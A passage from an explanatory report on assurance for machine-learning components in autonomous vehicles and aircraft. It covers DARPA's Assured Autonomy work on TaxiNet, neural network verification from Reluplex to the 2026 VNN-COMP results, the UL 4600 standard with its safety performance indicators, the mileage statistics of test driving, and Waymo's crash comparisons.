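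Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe the SGT team's work on a dynamic assurance case, a safety case that changes as the system operates. Most of a safety case is written argument for people, and they suggest updating that part between missions. During a mission, the aircraft needs a quantity it can compute, so they calculate an "assurance measure". For TaxiNet, this is the probability that the aircraft is really within 2 metres of the centreline.

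The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities change over time. It combines the current image, TaxiNet's estimates, the aircraft's likely earlier positions and an alarm for unusual images. It uses these to assign a probability to each of nine bands across the runway, then adds up the probabilities for the seven bands within the limit. It also projects about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

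In one simulated scenario the measure was about 95%. The claim fails if the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, and the system can then command the aircraft to slow down or stop. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but stop the aircraft more often. Asaadi and colleagues set the threshold with Boeing's engineers, using conservative assumptions and engineering judgement. They did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate, so a regulator could reasonably ask why it is not 10%.

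They built the model from about 37,000 simulated images and tested it in conditions on which neither it nor TaxiNet had been trained. The most striking results came from a TaxiNet network trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, the network's own estimates identified 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The assurance measure caught 99% of them but also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 am, false alarms fell to 2%, but the measure missed a fifth of the cases outside the limit.

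This is a large improvement for a second check on a poor network, and Asaadi and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" about it. They acknowledged that the validation was not exhaustive and that enough useful data was hard to get. They also left for future work whether the software that computes the measure is reliable, and a safety case that used the measure would need evidence of that too.

The team ran the measure on Boeing's system, with a display for the safety crew, so the measure reached step 2. The underlying idea is older than the program, since Denney and Pai had co-written a paper on dynamic safety cases in 2015. To illustrate this technical area, DARPA's 2017 briefing used a picture from NASA's Ames Research Center, next to where the SGT team worked. Existing research seems to have shaped this part of the program at least as much as the program shaped the research.

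### From separate studies to a safety case

A developer could not simply combine these TaxiNet results into one safety case. The allowed distance from the centreline was 1 metre in one study, 1.5 metres in another and 2 metres in a third, while the main proof used the runway's edges, at 10 metres. The proof applied to a tiny network, and the assurance measure to a much larger one. Fremont and colleagues also changed the network they were testing during their study. This variety is harmless in research, and even useful, but a safety case needs evidence about one version of the system, against one requirement, in one set of conditions.

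### What became of the tools

DARPA promised a set of public tools for commercial and defence use. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) was online by August 2021. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* describes a toolbox released through an online research community, with a further release planned through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It also lists workshops and a competition for neural network verification tools among the program's results. The release of the tools is not evidence that anyone relied on them.

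There is little evidence of adoption. Boeing and Northrop Grumman used the tools, but as paid participants. The Pentagon's operational test office listed the program on its website in May 2022, but the entry repeats DARPA's description and does not evaluate the work. None of these accounts names a military program, regulator or manufacturer that approved or deployed a vehicle partly because of the program's evidence, and none places that evidence at step 3 or 4. DARPA said in January 2020 that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

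The program had a clearer effect on DARPA's next round of funding. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for a new program in June 2022. In it, DARPA credits Assured Autonomy with tools for exploring a system's behaviour, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases, but identifies two remaining problems. Engineers could find defects in a network faster than before, but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. And a vehicle that keeps falling back to a safe mode may be safe but fail to complete its mission.

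Both problems had shown up in TaxiNet. Retraining dealt with the shadows but not the intersection, and a monitor with a 20% false alarm rate could keep an aircraft stationary for much of the day. DARPA responded by funding a different kind of component, which would combine neural networks with explicit rules and reasoning that engineers could check more easily. The call describes the gap, which is good evidence that the gap redirected research. New techniques also played a part, since DARPA cited recent successes with such hybrids as grounds for confidence. Some of the money went to SRI, which had worked on the first program. SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* page describes TrinityAI, a system SRI developed under that program, and lists $5.4 million for SRI under ANSR.

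Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) wrote *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* from outside the program, although Wigness works in US defence research, at the Army Research Laboratory. They credit Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring, but warn that a systematic way to identify the remaining gaps "will remain unclear" unless researchers coordinate on how such methods fit into the wider systems engineering process. They also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective the new techniques are.

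This criticism can hold even if DARPA produced a framework for assurance cases, as it claims. Such a framework can show which evidence is missing for one vehicle, but a Pentagon official choosing what to fund needs to know which evidence is missing across many vehicles and whether an existing tool could supply it.

Ellis and colleagues sorted the techniques by the stage at which an engineer would use them: development, a buyer's testing before acquisition, or service. They concluded that most research concerned development and that the other two stages needed more. This is a rough measure, because they based it on the number of references in each part of a preliminary survey. The finding is still awkward for Assured Autonomy, because continual assurance was supposed to keep a safety case valid after a system entered service.

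## Neural network verification, which began before the frameworks

The proofs that York, EASA and the TaxiNet researchers used or recommended come from the field of neural network verification. Its founding result appeared in February 2017, six months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy and almost a year before York's programme began. None of the four efforts can have caused that result, so the field is a useful test of how much such efforts direct research.

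### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The result concerned ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones that EASA's MLEAP contractors later used as a test case. ACAS Xu takes seven facts about an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

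Its designers worked out the best advice in advance for about 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Modern computers could easily hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version under about 120 megabytes that would run on older equipment.

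The designers trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. The best alternative they tried, a decision tree of up to 100 megabytes, disagreed with the table's advice in more than 6% of situations. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. To make it faster, the designers divided the work among 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters.

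They had avoided certifying new hardware, but now somebody had to certify the networks. Engineers can check every entry in a table, whereas a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no such test could rule out a faulty answer somewhere in between. (The TaxiNet proof is by a different Katz.)

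### A proof small enough to do by hand

The hidden units in these networks apply a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A unit that receives a positive number passes it on unchanged and is "active". If the number is negative, the unit outputs zero and is "inactive". Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two such units, and a version of it shows how a proof works:

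*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose the input *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and safety requires that the output *y* never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic covers every value of *x* by tracking the range of each quantity:

1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, *y*, lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that *y* never exceeds 2, which is true but not good enough. The bound is loose because the calculation lets both units output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

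Splitting the problem into two cases, according to whether the first unit is active, fixes this. If the unit is active, *x* is between 0 and 1, so −*x* is at most zero and the second unit outputs zero. Then *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, it outputs zero and *x* is between −1 and 0, so *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. Since these two cases cover every input, *y* never exceeds 1 and the network meets the requirement.

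### How Reluplex avoids most of the splits

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. For the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

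In the two-unit example, though, one split settled both units. Reluplex therefore splits as late as it can. It searches for an input that would break the property, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. A ReLU's output may temporarily be wrong for its input. The algorithm corrects these errors one at a time and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each quantity can take, which often shows that a unit must be active or must be inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

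In a test of eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

The main experiment used ten properties that the networks ought to have.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
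| **2.** In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network; refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| **3 and 4.** The advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| **5, 6, 9 and 10.** The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Each proved for 1 network | 5 to 50 hours each |
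| **7.** The advice is never a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically | Ran out of time | Not given |
| **8.** With a large vertical separation and previous advice of a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, which confirmed a problem the designers had already seen in simulation. Reluplex also refuted property 2, but the designers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and whoever wrote the property had not allowed for that. One of the ten requirements was therefore wrong, even though the networks had only a handful of inputs and the system's own engineers were available.

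On the usability scale, this work moved proofs about small controllers to step 2 in 2017, because the networks were a prototype from a real aviation project. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's use of ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, weakened the proofs. Their checks on the rounding error increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

### Progress through the competitions

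Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Participants choose their tools' settings before seeing the final test sets (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the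 other 1,182.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours to prove property 1 on the networks where it succeeded, so the best tools are now at least 80 times faster on that property. Some of the speedup comes from running on graphics processors.

The best tools also use better bounds. Interval arithmetic forgets how quantities are related, whereas α,β-CROWN bounds each unit with straight lines that keep track of its input. In the two-unit example, a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1 never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives:

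*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The *x* terms cancel, and the proof needs no split. On larger networks the bounds from these lines are still somewhat loose, so the tool splits on selected units and computes new bounds for thousands of cases in parallel.

Verification methods can now handle much larger networks. The most scalable method that the TIGARS team reviewed had handled hundreds of neurons. The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. Progress has been uneven, because difficulty also depends on the property and on how the developers trained the network. In a benchmark of much smaller networks that deliberately included hard cases, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems.

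Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems and giving no wrong answers in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Now that two people can build a near-winning verifier this quickly, it is becoming harder to attribute missing safety evidence to a shortage of good verifiers.

A safety case would also need evidence that the verifier itself is correct. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT may have done better because it suits these networks, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether a claimed proof is right, because its designers had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.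 Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check.

### What the proofs cover

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (June 2026) still described local robustness as the most widely studied property. A typical proof covers every change to an image that shifts no pixel by more than 1/255, or one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that network designers would ideally know whether a network is robust on all relevant images, but most tools check one image at a time.

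A developer who needs even these modest guarantees may have to accept a network that makes many more mistakes on ordinary images. The 2026 contest included a set of networks trained with methods designed to make robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of two brightness steps for 66%. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

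A safety case for a driverless car would need something closer to "the detector misses no pedestrian". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of the properties that current tools accept:

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) holds

Here *f* is the network, *P* describes the inputs of interest, and *Q* describes acceptable outputs. *P* and *Q* usually have to be simple limits on numbers. This suits ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities. For example, "the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards us" translates into ranges for the distance, the angles and the speeds.

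For the pedestrian requirement, *Q* is simple enough to state, since it requires only that one of the network's boxes cover the person. *P* would have to be true of exactly the pixel values that show a pedestrian, and that specification is missing, as it is for stop signs. Limits on individual pixels cannot define it, and a program that could evaluate *P* correctly for every image would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

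Cordeiro and colleagues describe the underlying problem as the lack of a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. The usual substitute is a small region around each image in a data set. Local robustness is so common because this substitute gives researchers a definition of *P* that they can write down, though it may not be the one they need.

Researchers have tried replacing the missing definition with a model of how images change, as DeepCert does for fog and the TaxiNet proof does with generated runway pictures. A benchmark in the competition models camera movement, with example limits of a hundredth of a millimetre for shifts and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. A car at 30 miles per hour moves about 45 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a proof within those limits covers very little of the camera's movement from one frame to the next.

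The network in the proof also differs from the one in the vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification often assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses this difference. In 2026 the competition's organisers had to specify particular software versions because a counterexample close to a limit could be valid on one system and invalid on another.

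### Have the benchmarks moved towards safety cases?

To some extent they have. The table compares several 2026 benchmarks by the number of values in each input and the best tool's result.

| Benchmark | Values per input | What the tools try to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Advice is right in specified encounters | 186 of 186 solved |
| Drone controller | 6 | Controller is stable within a specified region | 80 of 80 solved |
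| Safety certificates | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold for every state within set limits | 12 of 12 solved |
| Aircraft part wear | 400–800 | Estimates of remaining life respond sensibly to sensor readings | 62 of 62 solved |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | Small changes to an image do not hide an object | 66 of 72 solved |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | Small changes to an image do not alter the label | 36 of 45 refuted, none proved |
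| VGG-16 | 150,528 | Small changes to an image do not alter the label | 18 of 18 solved |

The properties that a safety engineer would recognise are mostly at the top, where the inputs are few and physically meaningful. Tools now solve those problems completely, but the networks are tiny, and the one in the drone benchmark has only 275 parameters. For images, the properties still concern small changes to known pictures. The YOLO benchmark comes closest to the pedestrian requirement, since it tests whether the network still finds the same object with at least one box. But the image is 52 pixels square, the designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and each problem starts from a picture in which the object is already known.

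*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, was designed mainly for local robustness and could not express properties involving several networks. A second version, released in 2026, can express them. Every benchmark in the main track now comes in this version, and four new ones in the secondary track exist only in it. One of the four tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically, meaning that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in that benchmark.

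The new language makes it easier to state relationships between networks or between inputs. It does not supply a definition of a pedestrian.

### What became of the ACAS Xu networks

Proving properties of the individual networks did not make the system safe, because an encounter consists of a series of decisions, with both aircraft moving between them and different networks taking over as the situation changes. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this whole loop of decisions and movement and found that the compressed networks were unsafe. Earlier simulations had shown that the networks performed well on average, but this did not rule out a rare sequence of advice that ends badly.

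Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) state in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the tables remain the certified logic. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the right advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their own network. Some of the difference may come from the tables, because those in the later study are considerably larger than the one the designers described in 2018.

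Boniol and colleagues instead compress the tables with decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns and reproduce the tables' advice exactly. If this works well enough on aircraft computers, ACAS Xu will not need a neural network, which will remove the evidence gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) keeps the network but stores the table's answer wherever the network and the table disagree. Its safety argument uses the same notation as AMLAS and matches the evidence, including formal verification, to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard for ML.

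Both solutions require a table that already defines the right answer. In the nine years since Reluplex, proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have not moved beyond step 2, because no certified version of ACAS Xu relies on the networks.

### What drove the field

A certification problem in one aviation project, ACAS Xu, shaped the founding paper. Two of its five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had built the networks, and the team thanked an official at the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine of the original properties. Without ACAS Xu, the paper would have lost its test case and most of its results. It would probably have kept its method, because the method grew out of decades of work on general-purpose solvers and the paper's acknowledged funding came from Intel.

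Research on adversarial examples better explains what the field did next. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate networks mislabel images. Katz and colleagues cited that finding and tested their own networks for the same weakness. They also cited two 2016 papers on robustness to small changes, neither of which involved aircraft. A field devoted to proving robustness would therefore probably have formed at about the same time without ACAS Xu. Robustness was also more accessible to researchers, because anyone with a public image collection could work on it, whereas properties like those of ACAS Xu require engineers who know what the system should do.

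Demand from assurance frameworks came later and had a smaller effect. The clearest example is a benchmark on aircraft part wear that Collins Aerospace introduced in 2022, a year after EASA's draft guidance. Collins proposed it to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together, and cited its joint study with EASA on formal methods. Some of the properties to be verified are ones a safety engineer might write, such as requiring the estimated life to fall within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven tools solved every problem in the benchmark in 2026, so researchers have largely met the demand at this scale.

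Research funding similarly helped to sustain a field that already existed. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge support from ANSR, DARPA's successor to Assured Autonomy, and from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. Most of the image benchmarks that researchers compete on still test small changes to known pictures, the weakness the TIGARS team complained about in 2019.

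## UL 4600 and the evidence road fleets rely on

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). But nobody has proved that the cars' neural networks detect every pedestrian. Developers of driverless cars support their safety claims with engineering records, simulation, test driving and, increasingly, the crash records of fleets in service. UL 4600 offers criteria for judging whether such evidence amounts to a safety case.

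### A standard for the argument

The first edition of UL 4600, published on 1 April 2020, ran to 281 pages. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, it was the car industry's first standard devoted to fully autonomous vehicles. An assessor who applies it examines the developer's safety case rather than the car. "We're not standardizing the product," explained Koopman, who led the drafting. The standard therefore contains no driving test.

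Most of UL 4600 consists of numbered clauses with lists of prompts under them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes five grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and "pitfall". The prompts are meant to stop a team from forgetting a hazard. A team can answer many of them by excluding a condition from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), but it must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) uses snow as an example in its scope text. A developer whose cars do not operate in snow must still show that a car caught in an unexpected snowfall can stop in its lane, and give evidence that such stops will be rare enough for the risk from stopped cars to be acceptable.

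UL does not define "acceptable". The scope text leaves the level of risk society should tolerate to law and ethics, and describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer can therefore address every prompt and still have no agreed threshold to meet, a gap that York's guidance also left.

The assessor must be independent but can work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team judge its technical content. The developer does not have to show the safety case to the public or to any outside company. This protects trade secrets, but an assessor could find a serious evidence gap without any researcher hearing about it.

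UL published the second edition of UL 4600 in March 2022. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking. The third edition followed a year later and extended the standard to trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### What it asks of the ML components

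The scope text names incomplete or biased training data, misleading sensor readings and imprecise simulation models, all of which affect ML directly. Developers have to consider these problems and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. For York's stop-sign detector, that might mean explaining why a shortage of photographs taken in heavy rain does not make the car unsafe.

UL 4600 gives researchers less to work on than EASA's objectives do. EASA's objective on generalisation bounds shows an applicant what sort of mathematical result would meet it. Under UL 4600, any argument about training data is acceptable if it convinces the assessor, whether it rests on more photographs, a second sensor or a lower speed limit in the rain. This flexibility lets a developer choose the cheapest adequate remedy, but the standard doesn't identify which method is missing.

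The underlying problem was still unsolved five years after the first edition of UL 4600. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that ML researchers mostly assume someone has already collected the data, whereas safety engineers need requirements for collecting it. The report calls for a new engineering discipline and puts tools for data near the top of its research agenda.

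### Safety performance indicators

The most distinctive part of UL 4600 covers safety after launch. A safety performance indicator (SPI) pairs a measurement with a threshold and ties both to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to act.

Koopman (2021) breaks the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into smaller claims, such as that the vehicle detects pedestrians and that it stops if it cannot steer around them. Suppose a developer claims that the camera network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. A safety performance indicator (SPI) could track how often the lidar finds a pedestrian that the camera missed. If this happens for five pedestrians in 10,000, the claim has failed, even if the car braked each time and hit nobody.

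This is a leading indicator because it can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators. Ratiu and colleagues point to a note in the standard that rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

An SPI can show that a claim is false but cannot prove that it is true. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, the count in the example does not change. Ratiu and colleagues add that safety cases are too large for developers to attach an SPI to every claim, so a failure can also start in a part that nobody is measuring.

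A new fleet also has little driving data. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) requires a vehicle to satisfy all its safety performance indicators at launch, but accepts that confidence in the results will be low at first and grow as more cars enter service. If an indicator fails, the response can go as far as grounding the fleet.

### Research that names a clause

The clearest case of research directed by UL 4600 comes from Ratiu and colleagues at Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and two German universities. They found that the standard requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) and gives many examples, but often does not explain why a set of SPIs should make a vehicle safer. They wrote out that argument and labelled its claims with the UL 4600 sections they are based on.

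They then listed eleven ways the argument could fail, such as a warning coming too late to prevent a crash. To catch such failures, they propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs themselves. One would raise an alarm whenever the fleet had a crash and no lower-level SPI had given a warning.

This paper takes its subject and most of its structure from UL 4600, and it appeared four and a half years after the standard's first edition. The paper describes its work as initial and does not test it on fleet data, so it is at step 1 on the usability scale.

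The other examples are less closely tied to UL 4600. Selva Kumar (2024), in a thesis from the Netherlands, based a set of SPIs for automated vehicles on the standard's principles. Wagner and Carlan designed their framework to help developers comply, but they worked at Edge Case Research, which had helped write the standard and sold related services. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600 and the paper by Ratiu and colleagues, but also the 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases, which predates the standard.

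All of this research is about monitoring and maintaining a safety case. It is very hard to find research on testing or verifying neural networks that cites a UL 4600 clause as its motivation. This may be partly because assessments are private and because the clauses list topics for developers to address without posing a technical problem.

### Why test driving cannot settle it

It is hard to show that a driverless car is safe by driving it a long way and counting the crashes, because human drivers kill people very rarely per mile.

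Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is:

P(no fatal crash) = e<sup>−*rn*</sup>

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the developer has to drive far enough that a fleet with rate *r* would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e<sup>−*rn*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

A 2016 RAND study used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are slightly better than human drivers takes much more driving, because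 the developer has to distinguish two low rates that are close together. That is why the RAND figure in DARPA's briefing for bidders was 11 billion miles.

Common events are much easier to study. Human drivers have roughly four police-reported crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, so about 740,000 miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. A developer can learn fairly quickly whether its cars have too many minor collisions, but learning whether they will kill fewer people takes much longer.

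The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. On a strict reading, the count starts again after every software update, which would be impractical for any developer. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out how much weight to give earlier driving when conditions change. In their example, a car has driven through winter without a failure, and an assessor who wants to know whether it is safe in summer is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous.

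With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, only about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor would still have doubts about comparing the seasons. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and an assessor with better grounds for the comparison could give the winter record more credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the software fixed and left updates for future work, although a fleet may update its software more often than the seasons change.

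### Scenarios, simulation and near misses

A developer that cannot drive far enough before launch can try to estimate the crash rate in pieces:

crash rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash when it does)

Simulation helps with the second factor. A team can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van a thousand times in an afternoon, instead of waiting years for it to happen on the road. But the total will be wrong if the list leaves out a dangerous situation or the team misjudges how often one occurs. The simulated car may also behave differently from the real one, as the TIGARS team found with its golf cart.

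*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous, realistic traffic, partly because it is hard to estimate a crash rate from tests of predefined scenarios. Its developers tested the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The simulated vehicle crashed about 4.2 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate the developers give for human drivers.

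The simulator told the planner exactly where every vehicle and traffic light was, so the result is evidence about planning but not about the ML components that interpret camera images. A high crash rate is also much easier to measure than a low one. At the human rate in that comparison, a car crashes about once in 540,000 miles, so simulating a driver that good would take over 2,000 times as much driving to produce the same number of crashes. Small inaccuracies in how simulated drivers behave would also matter far more.

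Another approach is to count surrogates, events such as near misses and hard braking that happen more often than crashes and may predict them. These counts can mislead because a car that fails to see a pedestrian does not brake hard. An update that made the network worse at finding pedestrians could therefore reduce hard braking while making the car more dangerous.

UL 4600 highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the crashes that followed, and correcting the predictions. This is a sensible check, but it needs a fleet already in service. Before launch, nobody knows how well the indicators predict crashes for a particular car.

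Judging by DARPA's briefing, the miles calculation seems to have influenced this research more directly than the wording of UL 4600. Wagner and Carlan describe "positive trust balance", a 2020 approach to deciding whether to launch when there isn't enough crash data. It combines testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road. This is probably the best approach available for a first deployment, though it requires the public to accept some risk based on the company's conduct.

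### What developers published

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, listed Aurora, Argo AI, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit among UL 4600's industry supporters, along with several insurers. Uber's unit published a safety case framework in 2020. Aurora, which later bought the unit, published its own in 2021. Waymo has published papers on how it decides its cars are ready and how it builds its safety case. Gatik, a driverless delivery company, bases its framework on UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

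These publications explain how the companies reason, but outsiders cannot use them to check the conclusion. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that Aurora's public version sets out a structure of claims without evidence for them. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of their template, which any developer can adapt, but the template contains no results. In York's terms, readers can see the boxes but not what the company has put in them, so they cannot tell which claims are well supported.

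The public argument for Waymo's safety now depends mostly on crash statistics, which outsiders can check to some extent.

### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of its driverless miles up to June. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that over 271 million miles, the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, against roughly 1,026 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

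The company's analysis follows several smaller comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises another that used insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, published its own study in July 2026 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*).

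| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes; 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims; 88% fewer property damage claims |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

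The main difficulty is counting the same kind of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers. Companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the federal government even when the damage is slight, but human drivers often don't report minor collisions. Kusano and colleagues corrected the human figures for underreporting, vehicle type and road type. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of all the automated vehicle crashes they read about, including those with a safety driver on board, only 22% met or might have met that standard.

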